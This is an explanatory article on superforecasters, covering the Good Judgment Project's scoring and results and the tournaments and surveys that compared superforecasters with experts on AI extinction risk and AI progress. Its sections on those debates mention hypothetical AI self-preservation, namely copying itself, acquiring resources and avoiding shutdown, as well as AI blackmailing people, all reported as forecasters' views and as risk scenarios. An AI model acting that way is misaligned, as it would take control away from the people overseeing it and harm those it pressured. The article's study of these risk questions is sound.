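# Superforecasters: where the label came from and what it carries in debates about AI risk

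## The tournament that produced the first superforecasters

A superforecaster is a person with an unusually accurate record of estimating how likely future events are. The word began as the name for the top 2% of volunteers each year in the Good Judgment Project, a research team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers at the University of Pennsylvania. The team won a forecasting tournament that the US government funded from 2011 to 2015. The capitalized word Superforecaster is a trademark of Good Judgment Inc., the company that followed the project. The word comes up in arguments about artificial intelligence because superforecasters in a 2022 exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, gave much lower probabilities of human extinction from AI than specialists did. It also comes up because researchers who test AI forecasting systems use superforecasters' scores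 as the human benchmark.

### How the tournament scored a forecast

The organisers used the Brier score, which takes the difference between the forecast probability of each possible outcome and the result (1 if it occurred, 0 if it did not), squares each difference, and adds up the squares. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a forecaster who puts 90% on an event and so 10% on its not happening. If the event happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02. If it does not, the score is (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62. Lower scores are better. A perfect score is 0, the worst possible is 2, and someone who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.50.

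Many later studies count only the squared gap for the event itself. This halves every score on a yes-or-no question, so the scale runs from 0 to 1. On this scale, the same two forecasts score 0.01 and 0.81, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25.

On either scale, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely and reports a probability q expects a score of 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q² on the 0–1 scale, which is smallest when q is 0.7.

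Statisticians split an average Brier score into calibration, minus resolution, plus variability. Calibration compares stated probabilities with how often such events happen. When a well-calibrated person gives events a 30% chance, about three in ten occur. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. A weather forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning has excellent calibration but no resolution. Variability depends only on the questions, so Brier scores from different sets of questions are a poor guide to who forecasts better.

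A score on a single question is also weak evidence of skill. One question in September 2011 was whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill someone by the end of the year. The project's best forecasters began near 20%, the base rate for a period that long, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. On a scale from 0 (best) to 2 (worst), trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone.

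### The first two years

The tournament was part of Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), a programme run by IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence community. Five university-based groups recruited their own forecasters and competed to give the most accurate probabilities on the same questions. One question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. According to *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019), IARPA chose questions on which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. The questions stayed open for 102 days on average. After two years, IARPA stopped funding every university group except the one from Pennsylvania, according to *The Superforecasters* in Luckbox magazine.

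Those two years covered 199 questions. The Good Judgment Project began with 2,246 volunteers, all with at least a bachelor's degree, 83% of them men and 76% US citizens. It paid them $150 for the first year regardless of their accuracy. Mellers and her colleagues randomly assigned volunteers to different kinds of training and ways of working. Some received no training, while others took a module of about 45 minutes on either imagining scenarios or probability. Those in the probability module learned to start from base rates, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Some volunteers worked alone, some worked alone but saw the spread of other people's forecasts, some worked in teams of up to 25, and some traded on a prediction market, where the price of a contract serves as the forecast. Probability training and teamwork both improved accuracy, and the random assignment means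 the improvement can safely be attributed to them.

For the second year, the researchers put the 60 best performers, five from each of the twelve combinations of training and working method, into five teams of 12. These 60 people were the first superforecasters. Mellers and colleagues report these average Brier scores for Year 2, on the 0–2 scale, for questions that stayed open at least a month.

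| Group in Year 2 | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Teams with probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Teams without training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Individuals with probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Individuals without training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |

On a yes-or-no question, a score of 0.40 means a forecast was about 45 percentage points from the truth, and 0.25 means it was about 35 points away. By the last week, the distances were about 28 points for trained teams and 19 for superforecasters. Superforecasters were already about as accurate in the first week of a question as people working alone were in the last.

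### Talent, teams and effort

If luck had produced the best scores of Year 1, the people who earned them should have fallen back towards the average in Year 2. Mellers and her colleagues found no sign of this regression to the mean and concluded that geopolitical forecasting is at least partly a skill.

The test cannot, however, separate the superforecasters' talent from the effect of their elite teams, because the researchers selected the 60 and put them in those teams at the same time. Ordinary teamwork alone improved scores. In the middle weeks of Year 2, trained individuals scored 0.36 and trained teams 0.28 (lower is better), a difference almost as large as the one between trained teams and superforecasters. Separating the two causes would have required leaving a random half of the best forecasters in ordinary teams, which the project did not do. Superforecasters also put in more effort.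 They made 7.8 forecasts per question on average, compared with 1.6 for members of regular teams, and answered 95 questions, compared with 61.

Later figures show slightly less stability. Across all forecasters, the correlation between accuracy in one year and the next was 0.65, and Kokotajlo notes that roughly 70% of superforecasters kept their status from year to year, which he describes as some regression to the mean. The group's average can hold steady even as about three in ten members drop out of the top 2%. The blogger Scott Alexander used the same two figures to reject luck as the explanation in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), which brought the research to many readers interested in AI risk. A correlation of 0.65 is hard to get by luck, but the superforecasters who stayed on top did so in elite teams, so their continued success again does not separate their ability from the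 effect of their surroundings.

The project's own researchers accept this. In *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015), Mellers, Stone and colleagues gave four explanations for the superforecasters' results: cognitive abilities and styles, task-specific skills, motivation, and an enriched environment. They wrote that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created". A companion paper, *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), looked at the wider pool of volunteers and found that accuracy was correlated with cognitive ability, political knowledge, open-mindedness, time spent deliberating and frequent updating. Knowing the subject therefore helped even in this tournament of generalists.

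A later analysis tried to say what superforecasters do better. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, with Tetlock and Mellers among them, treat an event as the outcome of a large sum of signals, Z*, and suppose that it happens when Z* is above zero. The forecaster works from an imperfect reading of that sum, Z. Three quantities then describe the forecaster:

- Bias is the difference between the average of Z and the average of Z*. It makes forecasts too high or too low across the board.
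- Information is the covariance of Z with Z*. It runs from 0, for someone who knows nothing relevant, to 1, for someone who knows everything.
- Noise is the rest of the variation in Z, which has no connection with the outcome. A forecaster who moves an estimate because of an irrelevant headline adds noise.

They fitted this model to forecasts made 30 days before each question resolved, using all four years of data. Trained ordinary teams scored 0.14 and superforecasters 0.08, this time on the 0–1 scale. In the model, superforecasters' lower noise accounts for a 16.9% reduction from the trained teams' expected score, their lower bias for 10.0% and their better information for 6.4%. The finding on noise is firm within the model, but the finding on bias is much less certain, with only a 73% probability that superforecasters were the less biased group.

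This changed the team's account, which had emphasized how sharply superforecasters read the news. Satopää and colleagues suggest that discipline may matter more than creativity. They point out that selection explains part of the result, since a forecaster with very noisy judgment is unlikely to reach the top 2%. They also found that about ten days before a question resolved, superforecasters became more biased than ordinary trained teams, because they pushed unlikely events too close to zero. The suspected cause is competition. Going from 5% to 0.5% improves the score slightly nearly every time and worsens it a lot only in the rare case that the event happens, which tempts forecasters who want to finish first.

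### The claim about intelligence analysts

The best-known claim about superforecasters is that they beat professional intelligence analysts by 30%, even though the analysts had access to secret material. It goes back to David Ignatius's Washington Post column of 1 November 2013, *More Chatter Than Needed*. Citing a participant in the project, Ignatius wrote that "the top forecasters" had done about 30 percent better than the average for analysts who could read intercepts. By February 2016, Slate Star Codex was making the claim about CIA analysts. In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) credit the 30% to "intelligent lay people" aided by the project's methods, and cite a study by Seth Goldstein, the IARPA programme manager, and colleagues.

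Goldstein's study compared two combined forecasts on 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. One came from the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, a classified market in which analysts traded, and the other from the Good Judgment Project's most accurate method. The market's Brier score, averaged over days, was 0.23 and the project's was 0.15. Lower scores are better, so the project did 34.7% better than the market.

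The project's forecast was an aggregate, a single probability that combined many people's forecasts. Its algorithms gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then "extremized" the result by pushing it towards 0 or 1. The reasoning is that people who reach the same view from different evidence know more between them than any one of them does, so their combined forecast should be more confident. For example, if two forecasters each say 80%, the odds are 4 to 1. Squaring those odds gives 16 to 1, or about 94%. (The project estimated the exponent from data; 2 is only an illustration.) According to the 2019 chapter, this method beat a simple average of a control group's forecasts by as much as 60%.

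In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review for the consultancy Arb Research, Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin (2022) found that Goldstein's comparison does not show that superforecasters outperformed the intelligence community. The winning method used the project's general pool of survey forecasters, which mixed superforecasters with far more ordinary volunteers. Leech and Yagudin had originally made the claim themselves. They corrected it after a commenter, Tim Oliver, objected, and a representative of Good Judgment Inc. confirmed that the study had no pool of only superforecasters.

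Leech and Yagudin also infer that the project's aggregation algorithm would have closed part of the gap if someone had applied it to the analysts' forecasts. When the project's volunteers used a prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts did in theirs, and the plain average of the volunteers' forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market. The large advantage appears only with the weighted and extremized aggregate. Goldstein and colleagues picked that method as the best of some twenty after the results were in, although they answer that several others came within 2% of it. The inference seems likely to be right, but nobody has published the test, so the algorithm's share of the gap remains unknown. Other possible causes are pay and a tendency among analysts to give secret information too much weight. Atanasov (2023), a member of the original project, also summarises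 research suggesting that the skill of the forecasters in a crowd may matter more than the aggregation method.

Two Good Judgment Inc. executives, Luis Enrique Urtubey De Césaris and Marc Koehler, replied for the company. They concede that no data compare individual superforecasters with individual analysts, and that imprecise language on the company's website had added to the confusion. They also note that fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed when Ignatius's column appeared, so the columnist's 30% figure may come from other, earlier data. Their defence relies on the following year, when superforecasters had their own prediction market and its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the winning algorithm. This argument is weak because it combines results from two years with different questions, and because failing to find a difference does not prove that two methods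 are equal.

Even a clear win over the analysts' market would not have shown that superforecasters beat domain experts, people with specialist knowledge of a question's subject. Christian Ruhl, a co-author of a University of Pennsylvania white paper on forecasting, noted in a comment on the review that the analysts may have been trading on questions outside their specialism. An expert on the Horn of Africa, for example, may have been trading on the price of the rouble. Leech and Yagudin found few studies that directly compared forecasters with experts. In the best of them, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally. Only one, an unpublished extension of earlier work, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters had an edge of about 3%. Leech and Yagudin were 99% confident that good forecasters beat the general public, and 40% confident that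 specialist knowledge could bring significant gains in fields such as machine learning.

Warren Hatch of Good Judgment Inc. objected that most of the studies in the review did not include Superforecasters, and said that the best results come from combining them with experts. The objection is fair, but the same gap leaves the claim that Superforecasters outperform experts without direct support. Some analysts also forecast well. In Policy Options, David Mandel reports that strategic intelligence analysts' forecasts in one study explained about three times as much of the variation in outcomes as forecasts by the political experts Tetlock had studied before the tournament. Mandel warns against declaring a victory for either side from studies that differ so much.

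### How the name spread

Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner popularised the word in 2015 with *Superforecasting: The Art and Science of Prediction*. By then the research had also led to a business, Good Judgment Inc., which holds the trademark and accredits people based on their scored forecasts, either in the original project or on its public forecasting site, Good Judgment Open. The company's *Want better forecasting?* follows an account of the noise research with an offer of custom forecasts, training and a monitoring service. The capitalised word is thus both a credential and a brand, and the company publishes many of the scores that support it. *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), by Good Judgment's staff, scored forecasts for 16 US races as they stood on the eve of the vote. On the 0–1 scale, Superforecasters got 0.086 and the prediction market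 Polymarket got 0.101, assuming that Mary Peltola won the undecided race in Alaska (0.108 and 0.130 if not).

In ordinary use, the word no longer requires such a record. In January 2020 Dominic Cummings, then chief adviser to the British prime minister, published a call for unconventional recruits to work in Downing Street. Andrew Sabisky, who came to work there, resigned in February after newspapers reported his past remarks on race and eugenics. Press reports called Sabisky a superforecaster, and Cummings told journalists to read Tetlock's book instead of listening to political pundits. In that dispute the word meant the type of outsider Cummings wanted in government, whether or not anyone had checked the person's forecasting record.

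## Superforecasters and experts on the risk of extinction from AI

The low estimates of AI risk that people attribute to superforecasters come mainly from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which Tetlock co-founded, organised it. The tournament brought together superforecasters, whose records came from short-range questions, and experts on threats to humanity. Both groups had to forecast as far ahead as 2100.

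### How the tournament worked

The tournament had 169 participants. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, though some accounts reverse the two numbers. According to Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the experts included well-published AI researchers, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and think-tank researchers who study existential risk in general.

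The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage, teams included both groups, and in the fourth, each team saw another team's forecasts and arguments. The organisers offered rewards for accuracy and for written rationales that made other people's forecasts more accurate, which gave participants a reason to argue well and to listen.

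The main results for 2100, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, are below. A catastrophe means more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 people remain. The experts are AI specialists in the two AI rows and experts of every kind in the others.

| Outcome by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
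|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

Experts gave higher estimates than superforecasters for every cause of extinction, including nuclear war and engineered diseases, but the gap was much wider for AI. The median AI expert thought extinction from AI was about eight times as likely as the median superforecaster did. Still, the superforecasters did not treat the risk as negligible. Their median estimate of extinction from AI, 0.38%, is about one chance in 260, and they put AI slightly ahead of biological threats as a cause of catastrophe (2.13% against 1.8%).

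### Scoring a forecast about 2100

Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades, so the organisers also asked participants to predict what the other participants would say. Someone who guessed that the median superforecaster would put AI extinction at 0.5% did better than someone who guessed 5%. The idea is that when two groups are both trying to be accurate and have much of the same evidence, thinking hard about the question yourself is a good way to predict the other group's answer.

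The method cannot detect an error that everyone shares. Other research has found that people who are good at predicting others' forecasts also tend to be accurate on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether this holds over decades.

In the XPT, participants who were better at predicting others' forecasts tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk. Those most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was. This is only weak evidence against their judgment, because people often assume that others think as they do, and most forecasts in the tournament were low. A participant who believed the risk was 0.3% and assumed that everyone agreed would have scored well without any insight into AI. A participant could also be right about AI while misjudging what the others believed. Accuracy on questions that have since resolved doesn't show whose estimates of extinction risk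 are better either, because the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between that accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

After months of argument, the two groups had barely moved towards each other. This puzzled the organisers, who had rewarded people for persuading each other and found that the groups often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years. They later suggested that participants had looked for evidence that confirmed their existing views, and had done so more freely on questions where they could not soon be proved wrong. They pointed out that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. A more charitable explanation could also be that these people expected danger only from systems far more capable than those of 2022, which would produce the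 same pattern.

Two readers of the results had simpler explanations for the gap. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never met the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a few months of discussion, shared with a dozen other topics, was too little time to absorb them. Peter McCluskey, who took part, did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. If they were right, longer discussion with better-informed people should have narrowed the gap.

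### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

FRI tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the risk of AI extinction below 1% in the XPT. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended some of this group.

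Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Sceptics read material on AI risk and questioned specialists, including one from Google DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which each had to summarise the other's views.

The central question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small movement came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited how governments and the public reacted after OpenAI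 released GPT-4 that spring.

*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), published in *Risk Analysis*, has a subtitle about "the limits of adversarial collaboration". By the end of the study, each side could list the other's best arguments much as the other side would have. This makes it hard to blame the disagreement on ignorance of the arguments, although summarising an argument is a modest test of understanding it.

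FRI chose people who disagreed strongly, so the 20% and the 0.12% do not represent AI experts and superforecasters in general. The median AI expert in the XPT had put the risk of extinction from AI at 3%. Both camps also included a mix of experts and forecasters, since two of the sceptics were domain experts and several of the concerned participants had strong public forecasting records.

### How to value a crux

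The participants' main task was to find cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates of the risk. Most of these had to be answerable by 2030 so that they would be useful soon.

Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% and thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. Their estimate will rise to 30% if the event happens and fall to 5% if it doesn't. These numbers are consistent, because 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. Learning whether the event happened will move their estimate by an average of 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8 percentage points, which makes this a very good crux.

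Now suppose the event has only a 1% chance but would still raise the estimate to 30%. If it does not happen, the estimate falls to about 9.8%. The estimate therefore moves by an average of 0.4 points. A very unlikely event can be a poor crux even if it is alarming, because the person expects to learn almost nothing from waiting for it.

The study used a logarithmic version of this calculation, so that a move from 0.1% to 0.2% could count for more than a move from 15% to 18%. Let u be the current estimate, p the chance of the event, and u₁ and u₀ the estimates if it does and does not happen. The value of the question is

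p × D(u₁, u) + (1 − p) × D(u₀, u),

where D(a, b) = a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b)). D measures how much someone's forecast improves, on a logarithmic scoring rule, when they move from b to a and a is correct. Rosenberg and colleagues then divided this value by that of a perfect question, one that would reveal for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. The invented crux with the 20% chance is worth about 14% of a perfect question.

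None of the real questions came close to that for the typical member of either group. The best question due to resolve by 2030 was worth 2.43% of a perfect question to the median concerned participant, and the best one for the median sceptic was worth 1.15%. Each participant's own best question was worth more, with a median of about 5% for the concerned group and 10% for the sceptics.

### The strongest cruxes

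The table gives each group's median estimate of the chance that an event will happen by 2030, followed by its median estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 if the event happens and if it does not. Each median can come from a different person, so the numbers in a row may not be exactly consistent with each other.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if yes / no | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if yes / no |
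|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1% / 0.10% | 25% | 25% / 22.78% |
| The median XPT superforecaster puts AI extinction by 2100 at 5% or more | 5% | 1% / 0.02% | 30% | 28% / 16.67% |
| Three of five named AI alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 20% | 6% / 32.39% |
| Major powers declare war on each other for at least a year | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% | 11.5% | 40% / 18.89% |
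| AI solves one of a list of famous open problems in mathematics | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% | 10% | 20% / 23.75% |

The question about dangerous abilities did the most to reduce disagreement between the two sides. It asks whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for such abilities, or a similar group will find that leading models have all three. A version of this question was the most effective one available for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant.

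Learning whether evaluators find these abilities would still not reduce the disagreement much. In the middle-ranking pair, the sceptic's estimate was 0.20% and the concerned participant's was 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If evaluators found the abilities, the concerned participant would go up to 30.5% and the sceptic only to 0.22%, so the gap would grow to about 30 points. If they did not, the concerned participant would drop to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19. The pair's combined forecast gave a much higher probability to the second result, and the researchers expected the question to close about 5% of the gap on average, or roughly one percentage point. Most of the expected agreement therefore comes from concerned participants lowering their estimates if evaluators do not find the abilities.

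For each group, the most informative question due by 2030 was whether people who already think like them would change their minds. Sceptics would take notice if superforecasters became worried. Concerned participants would take notice if alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, became less worried. That would not change the median sceptic's view at all, so finding out what alignment researchers think in 2030 would probably push the two sides further apart. Rosenberg and colleagues think each group responds to like-minded people more because of evidence than loyalty, since a change of mind by people whose reasoning you trust suggests that they have learned something important.

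Some popular topics were useless as cruxes. Neither faster US economic growth by 2030 nor a law requiring tests before companies deploy AI systems would change the median estimate in either group. Progress in most AI capabilities also mattered little. Both groups thought AI was unlikely to solve one of the famous mathematics problems by 2030, and said such a result would hardly change their estimates of the risk.

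These answers deserve caution, because participants gave most of them after about ten minutes' thought. One question asked about two AI-caused disasters, the second more destructive than the first. In the quick round, the concerned group's median risk estimate rose to 37% if this happened. After about an hour on the same question, the group put it at 17%. With only 11 people on each side, the ranking of many questions could also be due to chance. People may also not know what would change their minds. Concerned participants often said that particular policies would hardly affect their estimates, but some then lowered them because governments had started paying attention.

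### Why the disagreement remained

Despite their different headline forecasts, both sides thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The median probability was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned group. They disagreed about how quickly such systems would come to dominate the world, what goals the systems would have, and whether people could stop them.

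The median concerned participant gave 2045 as the year when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, and the median sceptic gave 2450. Sceptics expected a long tail of important tasks that would still need people, slow progress in robotics, and delays while businesses and governments adopted the technology. They also gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but that its cost or a collective decision to hold it back would prevent wide use. The concerned group gave this a 4% chance. Its members argued that AI would speed up AI research, and that a system without a robot body could still act through computers or by paying and blackmailing people.

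The two groups differed most over whether AI would deliberately cause extinction by 2100. The concerned group put the chance at 12% and the sceptics at about 0.02%. Concerned participants relied heavily on instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives an intelligent agent reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Humans could then be an obstacle even to an AI that had nothing against them. Sceptics accepted that this was possible but saw no good evidence that it was likely. They thought that most goals an AI might have would not require killing everyone, and that doing so would be very hard.

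Participants also disagreed about how people would respond. Many sceptics expected early accidents to lead to regulation and better safeguards. Concerned participants thought competition would push companies to take risks, and that people might not get a chance to learn from their mistakes with a sufficiently capable system.

These differences stemmed from a disagreement about the burden of proof. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Sceptics thought it was the claim that a species hundreds of thousands of years old would die out within a lifetime. They started from base rates, which suggest that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group thought it was the claim that humans would survive alongside something much more intelligent. Their own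 base rate came from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived.

The same difference appears in how the two sides calculated the risk. Sceptics tended to list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants tended to list the things that must go right for it to survive. To illustrate with invented numbers, if five things must go wrong and each has a 30% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the risk is only 0.24%. If five things must go right and each has an 80% chance, the risk is 67%. The result depends almost entirely on which list you start with. Neither calculation is worth much unless every item on the list really is necessary, and the participants had mostly theory and analogy to judge that by.

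### The next thousand years

The groups' forecasts were closer when FRI asked about a longer period and a wider range of harm. The outcomes now included AI causing extinction, halving the world's population, and leaving people with very low well-being (below 4 on a 10-point scale in the median country). These were the median chances that one of them would happen.

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
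|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of these in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlighted the result that even some sceptics see a real chance of an AI catastrophe within 1,000 years. This suggests that part of the disagreement is about timing. But the question also counts outcomes far milder than extinction, so the groups' similar estimates do not mean that they agree about the chance of extinction. Forecasts for 3023 are also even harder to trust than forecasts for 2100. Participants on both sides stressed how unsure they were.

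Some sceptics were concerned even though their estimates were low. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% chance that 60% of humanity would die than to a 25% chance, because both were far too high.

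## How superforecasters did on AI progress, and whether to defer to them

Nobody can score the XPT's forecasts for 2100 yet, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025, on subjects that included AI, renewable energy, carbon capture and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute could not distinguish the overall accuracy of superforecasters from that of experts answering questions in their own field. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be chance. Both groups greatly underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more than the experts did.

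### The 2025 scoring

The table shows the probability each group gave in 2022 to the results that AI systems went on to achieve.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions up to postgraduate level) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
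| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Neither group did well. Their Olympiad forecasts had Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, on a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

Experts gave each of the four results between two and four times the probability that superforecasters did. If the results were independent, all four together would be about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters', which would be strong evidence for the experts. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so one mistaken belief about that could have caused every miss. Together they may be only slightly stronger evidence than a single result, which favors the experts by at most 4 to 1.

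Superforecasters' caution helped them on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. A general habit of expecting slow change would explain both the smaller errors on climate and the larger ones on AI. Superforecasters' overall parity with experts is therefore a poor guide to how they will do on AI.

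Individual forecasters in both groups did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which favors such rules. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the widest gap between groups. Still, there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and none that it beat the trend rule.

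The institute sorted participants into four bands by their accuracy on the resolved questions. The more accurate bands were not consistently more or less worried about the risks by 2100.

### Newer forecasts

Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has also run a monthly survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). FRI's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year project with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, compared some of its forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less.

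On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Todd forecast that the best AI system would score 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel expected. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters also expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion a year in July. Even if benchmarks exaggerate AI's usefulness, that would not explain the error in the revenue forecast, because revenue measures what customers pay.

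Todd's informal comparison covers a selection of questions and gives no overall score for each group. It also includes a success for the cautious view, since most forecasters expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by now, and Todd agrees there have been none.

Superforecasters have changed their views since. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares answers from summer 2025 with those from April and May 2026. Respondents rated how much AI will matter by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards rank at 7 and electricity at 8. Superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, and experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The same people answered both times, so the increases cannot come from a change in who answered.

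On some questions, superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts do. The median superforecaster expects that by 2028 AI will complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, while the median expert expects this by 2030. Both groups give an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The survey defines AGI as AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all valuable non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. If the panel does agree, the median superforecaster expects that to happen in 2047 and the median expert in 2050.

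Together, the superforecasters' two answers imply a chance of roughly 40% by 2047. In a survey at the end of the XPT in 2022, the median superforecaster had put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 13%. The forecasters and the definitions differ, but the gap is so wide that superforecasters most likely did change their minds.

Less is known about whether superforecasters have also become more worried about catastrophe. Between May and June 2026, LEAP participants estimated the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance, the median expert 62% and the public 35%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The XPT used a much higher threshold for catastrophe, the death of more than 10% of humanity.

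The Forecasting Research Institute's summary in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives only the experts' median forecasts for an AI-caused catastrophe on that scale. They put the chance at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The AI specialists in the XPT had said 12% by 2100. LEAP's panel is a different and broader group that includes economists and technologists as well as computer scientists (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025), so the lower figure does not show that experts have become less worried.

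### Does faster progress mean greater risk?

People who underestimated AI progress did not necessarily underestimate the danger. An estimate of catastrophe has at least two parts, the chance that very capable AI arrives and the chance that it then causes a catastrophe. Someone who puts the first at 50% and the second at 1% estimates the total risk at 0.5%. If they learn that such AI is certain to arrive, their estimate rises only to 1%. The benchmark results are direct evidence about the first part but much weaker evidence about the second.

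The sceptics in FRI's 2023 adversarial collaboration, most of them superforecasters, expected AI to outperform humans at almost all mental work by 2100, yet put the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.12%. They said that AI solving a famous mathematics problem by 2030 would hardly change that estimate. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The sceptics had thought such a breakthrough twice as likely as the concerned group did, so the people most worried about AI did not always expect the fastest progress.

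Speed can still affect the second part of the estimate. Fast progress leaves less time to find safeguards and pass laws, and the sceptics were confident partly because they believed AI would take centuries to become the main force in the world. The LEAP experts' median estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 2% if progress until 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In the XPT, superforecasters said that AGI arriving by 2070 would more than quadruple their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100. Applying that increase to their median of 0.38% gives a little over 1.5%, about half of the AI experts' 3%.

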